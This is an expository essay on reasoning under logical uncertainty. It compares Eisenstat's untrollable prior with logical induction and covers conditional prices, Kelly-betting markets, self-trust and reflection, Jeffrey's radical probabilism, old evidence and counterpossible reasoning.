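Let μ be a probability distribution over sentences that gives every sentence a positive chance. The procedure draws one sentence after another from μ and rejects any that contradict those already accepted, using only the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Eisenstat interprets the sequence of accepted sentences as the reasoner's model of the order in which theorems will reach her. When she sees a proof of s on day n, she conditions on "the nth sentence in the sequence is s", not merely on "s is true".

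A small example shows the difference. Suppose that after the publication of "φ implies ψ" only four draws matter, φ, "not φ", ψ and "not ψ", each with a chance of 1/4. The probability of φ is the chance that the remaining draws make it true:

| Next draw | Chance | Chance that φ is then true |
|---|---|---|
| φ | 1/4 | 1 |
| "not φ" | 1/4 | 0 |
| ψ | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| "not ψ" | 1/4 | 0 |

The total is 3/8. Ordinary conditioning gave 1/3. The new theorem still counts against φ, because a draw of "not ψ" would now rule it out. But it does not make φ itself any less likely to be the next draw. However many implications a troll proves, that chance is at least μ(φ) until the published theorems settle φ. By the same reasoning applied to "not φ", the probability of an unsettled φ always satisfies

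μ(φ) ≤ P(φ) ≤ 1 − μ(not φ).

If φ and "not φ" each have a 1% chance of being drawn, conditioning on any sequence of theorems keeps the probability of φ between 1% and 99% unless the theorems prove or disprove φ.

These limits alone would let the probability of φ swing between 1% and 99% forever, so convergence needs a separate argument. Consider a finite collection of sentences that includes φ and "not φ" and leaves out only 0.01% of the total probability under μ. The chance that the procedure draws a sentence outside the collection before it draws φ or "not φ" is at most about 1%. A finite collection has only finitely many combinations of true and false, so after some day no new theorem rules out any more of them. From then on, a new theorem can affect φ only through sentences outside the collection, so it can change the probability of φ by at most about 1%. Larger collections make this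 bound as small as we like, so the probability of φ converges.

The limit depends only on which sentences the reasoner eventually sees, not their order. If she eventually sees every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent for PA. A troll who controls the order can therefore delay her convergence but can't change the limit.

### What Eisenstat's prior gives up

The protection is uneven because the chances under μ add up to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can have a chance above 1%. For any other sentence, the guaranteed minimum is 1% or less, and for most it is far smaller. A commenter in the discussion of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's illustrated account of the result, considered this a weaker form of trollability that still matters, since a troll could move the probability of all but finitely many sentences across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. The commenter added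 that infinitely many sentences may be essentially alike, such as the instances of one general claim, but the prior can strongly protect only finitely many of them.

Eisenstat's reasoner also never learns how theorems are selected. She assumes that each new theorem is a random draw from μ, subject to consistency with the earlier ones. If a troll shows her a thousand theorems of the form "x implies t", she still expects the next one to be an ordinary draw. The limits on her probabilities hold, even though this assumption is false, because she never revises it. Another commenter called the solution "a bit cheaty" for this reason.

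Mennen's argument about waiting times also applies to the prior. The reasoner has to wait until all the relevant relations within a finite collection have appeared, and no program can calculate how long that takes.

### The cost of exact conditioning

Conditioning is a simple rule, but applying it exactly can take a lot of computation. With n atomic sentences, which the reasoner treats as units, there are 2^n combinations of true and false. Pettigrew's three sentences gave eight worlds, and 100 sentences would give about 10^30. A reasoner who stores a probability for each world has to check every world whenever she learns a theorem, remove those in which it is false and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

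Garber's entailment sentences make the list longer. Five hypotheses and five pieces of evidence are ten sentences, and the possible entailments from a hypothesis to a piece of evidence add 25 more. These 35 atomic sentences give about 34 billion worlds. His pocket calculator is practical only if the scientist enters very few sentences.

Conditioning is still difficult with a compact prior. The coin-toss prior needs no list at first, because every atomic sentence is independent of the others, but published theorems connect the sentences. To compute the probability of x after a hundred such theorems, the reasoner has to count the combinations that satisfy all of them and find the fraction in which x is true. Nobody knows a fast general method for this counting. Eisenstat's procedure similarly has to check whether each draw contradicts the earlier sentences, and the known general methods take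 exponential time in the worst case. LIA does not avoid this difficulty either.

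## Where logical induction departs from Bayesian updating

A logical inductor's conditional probabilities behave much as a Bayesian would want. But when the deductive process outputs a theorem, the logical induction criterion does not require prices to move to the previous day's probabilities conditional on that theorem.

### Conditional prices

Garrabrant and colleagues define the conditional price of φ given ψ from two prices on the same day:

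P_n(φ | ψ) = P_n(φ and ψ) / P_n(ψ).

If ψ costs 50 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 30 cents, the conditional price of φ given ψ is 60 cents. The definition caps this price at $1 because early prices can be incoherent. On day 17, for example, a market might price "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, which would make the uncapped price $12. The conditional price is also $1 whenever ψ costs nothing.

If you replace every price in a logical inductor, on every day, with the conditional price given ψ, the result is a logical inductor over the deductive process with ψ added. This is a theorem in the 2016 paper.

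The theorem holds because traders can place bets that are called off if ψ is false, like the bookmaker's ticket in Lewis's argument. Suppose a trader wants to buy φ at the conditional price of 60 cents. In the original market, it can buy one share of "φ and ψ" for 30 cents and sell 0.6 shares of ψ for 30 cents, so it pays nothing on balance. If ψ is false, both holdings are worthless. If ψ is true, the trader owes 60 cents and collects a dollar if φ is also true, exactly as if it had bought φ for 60 cents. A trader that exploited the conditional prices could therefore exploit the original ones too. (A full proof also has to deal with the cap and with days on which ψ is very cheap.)

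The theorem also covers a growing list of conditions. If we start with a logical inductor that knows only pure logic and condition its prices on one more axiom of PA each day, we get a logical inductor for PA. This works because the limit gives all the axioms together a positive probability. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that we cannot condition Solomonoff's universal semimeasure in the same way, because it does not give the axioms together a positive probability.

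### After the proof of ψ

The theorem compares two markets. It does not relate one day's prices to the next day's. Suppose the prices on day 99 are:

| | ψ true | ψ false |
|---|---|---|
| φ true | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| φ false | 0.20 | 0.40 |

For example, φ might be priced at 40 cents, with a conditional price of 60 cents given ψ, when the deductive process outputs ψ on day 100. A Bayesian who learned only ψ would move φ to 60 cents. A logical inductor may price φ at 15 cents or 95 cents that day, because changing one day's prices never violates the logical induction criterion. The logical induction algorithm (LIA) might leave φ at 40 cents, since theorems affect its prices only through its traders.

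Later prices don't have to return to 60 cents either. As the price of ψ approaches a dollar, the price of "φ and ψ" approaches the price of φ, so the gap between the conditional and ordinary prices of φ on the same day shrinks to zero. Both could approach 25 cents. Hacking drew the same distinction in his 1967 paper. The laws of probability relate the probabilities a person holds at one time, and it takes a further argument to show that she should adopt her old conditional probability when she learns something.

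A trader may profit from the gap. If φ jumps to 95 cents on day 100, a trader that bought the called-off bet at 60 cents can sell φ and keep 35 cents. But this gap occurs only once, when the process first publishes ψ, and the criterion permits finite gains. A trader could exploit the market only if such gaps kept recurring and it could predict them efficiently.

### Two inductors over the same process

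The criterion also allows two logical inductors to disagree permanently. Let φ be an undecidable sentence whose price in some logical inductor approaches 50 cents. We can build a second market by taking the first market's prices each day, multiplying the odds of φ by 9, and adjusting all other prices to match, as a Bayesian would after seeing evidence nine times as likely if φ is true as if it is false. (This again needs a cap while prices are incoherent.) The price of φ in the second market approaches 90 cents.

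The second market is also a logical inductor. Every trade in it corresponds to a trade in the first market that wins or loses nine times as much in worlds where φ is true, and the same amount in other worlds. For example, buying one share of φ at 90 cents in the second market gains 10 cents if φ is true and loses 90 cents if it is false. The corresponding trade in the first market, buying 1.8 shares at 50 cents, gains 90 cents if φ is true and loses 90 cents if it is false. Bounded losses stay bounded and unbounded gains stay unbounded when multiplied by nine, so a trader that exploited the second market would have a counterpart that exploited the first.

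The two markets price φ differently on every day that its price is strictly between 0 and 1, and also in the limit. Other multipliers could produce any limit strictly between 0 and 1. If PA proved φ, both prices would approach 1. So for undecidable sentences, choosing a logical inductor involves the same kind of freedom as choosing a Bayesian prior.

### How betting can reproduce Bayes' rule

In some markets, traders' shares of the total wealth change exactly as probabilities do under Bayes' rule. Suppose two traders have 50 cents each. Trader 1 gives φ a probability of 0.9, and trader 2 gives it 0.3. Each bets all its money on φ and "not φ", in proportion to the probabilities it gives them. This strategy, called Kelly betting, maximizes the expected logarithm of a bettor's wealth.

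The traders buy one share of φ for 60 cents and one share of "not φ" for 40 cents. They spend a dollar in total, and one of the two shares will return a dollar, so they break even.

| | Trader 1 | Trader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Money before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spent on φ | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Spent on "not φ" | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Money if φ is true | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Money if φ is false | 0.125 | 0.875 |

Bayesian updating gives the same numbers if two hypotheses, each with a prior probability of 1/2, replace the traders. The first gives φ a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.3, so the overall probability of φ is 0.6, the same as the price. If φ turns out to be true, Bayes' rule raises the first hypothesis's probability to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75, which is trader 1's new wealth. If the traders and their matching hypotheses then give another sentence probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, its price and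 its Bayesian probability are both 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7.

A Bayesian who averages several hypotheses can be described as a market of Kelly bettors. This description is exact only if every trader assigns a probability to every sentence in the sequence and each bet pays out before the next one is made. LIA's traders don't have to assign a probability to every sentence, and proofs are often too slow for each bet to pay out before the next.

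### Betting on a single pattern

A hypothesis in a Bayesian average has to give a probability to everything the reasoner might observe next, whereas a trader can specialize in a single pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues describe groups of seven sentences in which exactly three are true, though it is hard to tell which three. A trader can exploit this pattern by buying all seven whenever they cost less than $3 in total and selling all seven whenever they cost more, without estimating the probability of any single sentence. If an efficient program can write out the groups, the total price of the nth group on day n approaches $3 as n grows.

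Among the other traders, one may have found that the first of the seven sentences implies the second, and another that the fifth is false. Their trades move the individual prices while the total stays near $3. To get the same effect, a Bayesian average would need hypotheses that combine these facts and also assign probabilities to everything the facts leave open. Kosoy's incomplete models avoid this requirement for ordinary sequences of observations.

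Logical inductors also learn statistical patterns. Suppose no efficient strategy can select very late digits of π among which 7 appears more or less than 10% of the time. A trader could then profit on average by buying "this digit is a 7" whenever it costs less than 9 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth such sentence on day n approaches 10 cents.

A trader can base its trades on the market's own record. If 90% of the sentences that cost about 80 cents have turned out true, it can buy at 80 cents regardless of what the sentences mean. Such trades push the prices toward calibration. If a fast program can check how each sentence in a selection turned out before the market has to price the next, the average error on the selection approaches 0. Without such feedback, the average error is only guaranteed to keep returning close to 0 and may drift away in between. A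 Bayesian average cannot correct such errors unless one of its hypotheses already makes better predictions.

### No expected net update

Suppose a detective thinks it 30% likely that Miss Scarlet is the murderer. A laboratory result due tomorrow has a 25% chance of raising this to 90% and a 75% chance of lowering it to 10%. The detective's expected probability tomorrow is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, the same as her probability today. If it were higher, she would have reason to raise her probability now. For a Bayesian, this equality follows from conditioning. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of it for logical inductors without assuming that prices move by conditioning.

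For a quantity X between 0 and 1, a logical inductor's expected value on day n is the average of its prices for the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", and so on up to "X > (n−1)/n". With n = 4 and prices of 1.00, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.20, the expected value is 0.65.

Now take any sequence φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … that an efficient program can write out, and choose a later day f(n) for each n, such as 2n. (The main requirement is that a program can compute f(n) in a number of steps polynomial in f(n).) By the theorem on no expected net update, the gap between

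- the price of φ_n on day n, and
- the value the market expects on day n for the price of φ_n on day f(n)

shrinks to 0 as n grows.

Demski gives a betting argument for the same principle. Suppose φ costs 40 cents and its expected price next month is 50 cents. A bookmaker buys φ for 40 cents. He also sells a certificate for 50 cents, which will pay its holder whatever φ costs next month. A month later, he sells φ and uses the proceeds to pay the holder. The two amounts are equal, so he keeps 10 cents whether the price went up or down.

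A stronger theorem adds a weight w between 0 and 1, which may depend on the prices up to day f(n). For a quantity X_n, it states that

expected value of (X_n × w) ≈ expected value of (later estimate of X_n × w),

where "later estimate" means the expected value of X_n on day f(n), and the approximation becomes exact in the limit.

This brings back part of Bayesian conditioning. Let X_n be 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose the deductive process settles ψ_n early enough that its price on day f(n) is close to 1 or 0, and use that price as w. The left side is then close to the price of "φ_n and ψ_n". The right side counts later prices of φ_n only in the cases where ψ_n was proved. As long as the price of ψ_n does not shrink to 0, dividing both sides by it gives

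conditional price of φ_n given ψ_n ≈ expected later price of φ_n, if ψ_n is proved.

A conditional price of 60 cents is therefore compatible with an even chance that the price of φ_n will rise to 90 cents or fall to 30 cents after the proof. The market's own expectation of the later price has to match the conditional price, but the actual later price can differ. Demski recommends a similar rule to people who update by methods other than conditioning, though he warns that the rule may need extra conditions.

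### Self-trust and the reflection principle

A different weight shows how a logical inductor treats its own later prices. Suppose w is 1 if the price of φ_n on day f(n) will be above 70 cents, and 0 otherwise. If the market gives this a 20% chance, the right side of the equation is at least 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. So the market must price "φ_n is true and will cost more than 70 cents" at about 14 cents or more. The current probability of φ_n, given that it will later cost more than 70 cents, is therefore at least about 0.14 / 0.2 = 70%. Garrabrant and colleagues call this self-trust.

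Bas van Fraassen proposed a stricter rule, the reflection principle, in 1984. Given that your probability for φ tomorrow will be exactly p, your probability for φ today should be p. You can't always follow this rule if you can reason about your own probabilities. Let χ be a sentence that is true exactly if its probability on day n is below 0.8. Given that this probability will be 0.79, χ is certainly true, so your probability for it today should be 1, not the 0.79 that the principle requires. Given that it will be 0.8 or more, χ is certainly false, so your probability for it today should be 0.

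The self-trust theorem avoids this conflict by using a weight w that rises gradually from 0 to 1 over a small range of prices just above the threshold, instead of jumping. For a sequence of sentences like χ, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on the critical day approaches 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can reliably predict which side it will fall on. The market's expected value of w for the 80-cent threshold therefore ends up near 0, as do both sides of the inequality.

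Critics of the reflection principle also ask why someone should trust opinions she will form after taking a mind-altering drug. Demski answers that she should trust only the results of a reasoning process she endorses. For a logical inductor, this process is a mathematically defined sequence of prices, so the theorem gives no reason to trust what the computer displays after a fault has changed its memory.

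A logical inductor's self-trust does not automatically extend to other logical inductors. According to Demski, one inductor need not defer to another about undecidable sentences, even if the other has run for far longer. He expects inductors to come to trust each other on questions where they get enough feedback, but he bases this on an unpublished theorem. All these results about future prices are also asymptotic.

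### Radical probabilism

Demski defends this looser kind of updating by appealing to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who also defended the Bayesian account of old evidence. Jeffrey, who called his view radical probabilism, rejected the assumption that learning always means becoming certain of some proposition. Someone who sees a cloth in dim light may become 80% confident that it is red without being able to name any fact that she learned for certain.

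For such cases, Jeffrey offered a generalization of conditioning. If an experience changes her probability for "red" to c, her new probability for any other sentence A is

c × P(A given red) + (1 − c) × P(A given not red).

Suppose she thinks the cloth is 90% likely to be hers if it is red, and 20% likely otherwise. If her new probability c that the cloth is red is 0.8, her new probability that it is hers is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. Ordinary conditioning is the case where c is 1. Jeffrey did not think that rational people must always follow this rule either, because the rule assumes that the experience leaves the two conditional probabilities unchanged.

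Demski finds Jeffrey's position much easier to motivate with mathematics than with the cloth example. A reasoner can change her mind about a mathematical statement just by thinking longer, and she can't predict the result without doing the thinking. The betting argument for conditioning assumes that she has a plan for how to update on each thing she might learn, and that the bookmaker knows this plan. Without it, he doesn't know which bets to offer today. Demski concludes that the argument applies only to reasoners who know how they will update.

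A bookmaker can still exploit some patterns in her changes of mind, so her probabilities have to converge, her present probability has to match the average she expects in future, and her record should become calibrated. Demski emphasizes that Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee convergence or calibration when all the hypotheses are wrong. His example is a reasoner who considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads 1/3 of the time or 2/3 of the time. Each toss doubles or halves the odds between them. With probability 1, the numbers of heads and tails become equal infinitely often. Each time, both hypotheses are back at probability 1/2, and the next toss moves them to 1/3 and 2/3, so the reasoner's probabilities never converge.

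### The best Bayesian answer

A Bayesian can reply that the example shows only that she should have included the hypothesis of a fair coin. Demski responds with harder sequences, such as 5 heads, then 25 tails, then 125 heads and so on, but the Bayesian can keep adding hypotheses. He admits he doesn't know who would win in general. He also accepts that Solomonoff's method, which includes every computable hypothesis, scores nearly as well as any computable predictor even when none of its hypotheses is true.

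That guarantee covers only the predictions made just as each observation arrives. Suppose the observations are a theorem prover's results, one sentence at a time. A slightly faster copy of the prover predicts each result just before it appears and so gets a perfect score, even if it made no useful predictions earlier. In a logical inductor, traders can buy and sell a sentence long before its proof arrives, so the earlier prices matter too.

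A Bayesian can also argue that learning always provides a proposition to condition on. One of Demski's readers suggested that a machine uncertain about what its camera saw can still be certain that it received a particular message from the camera. It can condition on that fact and allow for camera faults when it decides what the message shows. Jeffrey replied that no clear boundary separates the observation from the processing that follows. The reader answered that any machine that performs Bayesian updates must have such a boundary somewhere, since the update has to start from some input.

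Demski conceded that this works for many everyday cases, but he thinks the market is different. LIA finds new prices by searching for a point where the traders' demands balance, and there may be several such points. We can always describe the change in prices as a response to evidence by choosing suitable multipliers for the odds, like the factor of 9 above. Judea Pearl calls such a multiplier virtual evidence. But we can work out the multipliers only after the search has found the new prices, so the search doesn't use Bayes' rule. The reader agreed that logical induction differs from the camera here.

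I think the Bayesian's best answer is Eisenstat's prior. It shows that a computable reasoner can update on theorems purely by conditioning and still converge, so uncertainty about mathematics does not by itself force anyone to give up conditioning. Demski calls that prior "pretty dumb" and expects, though it has not been proved, that any prior that avoids trolls will have similar faults. If he is right, a Bayesian has to choose between stable beliefs and learning from patterns in the theorems she sees. Radical probabilism has a drawback too, because it permits almost any change in belief on a single occasion and so gives little advice about a single proof.

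### Old evidence in the market

A market can treat old evidence as Garber's scientist does, by pricing the evidence e at a dollar and the unproved claim "h entails e" at less. But the logical induction criterion does not require h's conditional price given the entailment to be higher than its current price, or h's price to rise to that level when the entailment is proved.

A second part of the problem is that people think of some hypotheses late, then give them credit for explaining what was already known. Garrabrant and colleagues observe that an ideal Bayesian tracks the probability of every possible hypothesis from the start, so evidence she already has cannot suddenly make one more probable.

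LIA does not automatically give a new trader credit for how well its strategy would have done before it joined. Suppose a trader joins the firm on day 1,000. Its strategy would have given 90% to each of ten earlier theorems that the market priced at 50 cents. A Kelly bettor using that strategy from the beginning would have multiplied its money by 1.8 each time, or by about 357 in all. The new trader gets none of these winnings and starts with the weight set by its place on the list.

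Old evidence can still affect prices through a trader that is already active. An efficient trader can search the published theorems for simple patterns, score each pattern by how well it fits them, and bet on the highest-scoring ones. When it finds a new pattern, it can give that pattern full credit for fitting theorems that were already published. How much this moves prices depends on the trader's wealth and on the traders that oppose it. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the case for both old evidence and false suppositions as "interesting but unclear", and list neither among the demands that their algorithm satisfies.

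### Supposing something false

Mathematicians can often say what would follow if a theorem were false. For example, they may say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves, a type of equation studied in number theory, without a property called modularity. Classical logic can't be used to single out such consequences, because a theorem's negation contradicts the axioms and everything follows from a contradiction. Philosophers call these questions counterpossible. Garrabrant and colleagues add a case from decision theory, in which a deterministic program evaluates what would happen if it chose a, b or c, although only one of those choices is possible.

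Conditional prices may offer an answer. While ψ still has a positive price, the market has a conditional price for every sentence given ψ, even if PA will later refute ψ. These prices may reflect sensible connections that traders have already found, but the theorem about conditional prices doesn't guarantee that they do. Adding ψ to a deductive process that will refute it makes the process's list inconsistent after finitely many days. From then on no world is plausible, so no trader can have unlimited gains in plausible worlds. Every sequence of prices then satisfies the criterion, including absurd ones.

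Conditional prices also become less stable as the price of ψ falls. Suppose ψ is priced at 0.1 cents and "φ and ψ" at 0.09 cents, so the price of φ conditional on ψ is 90 cents. An error of up to 0.05 cents in the price of "φ and ψ" can put the conditional price anywhere from 40 cents to the cap of a dollar. If the price of ψ is zero, the definition sets every price conditional on ψ to a dollar, so φ and "not φ" both get conditional probability 1.

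One way around this is to use a deductive process whose axioms are too weak to refute ψ. The theorem then applies to the conditional prices. But someone has to decide which axioms to drop, and different choices can give different answers about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false.
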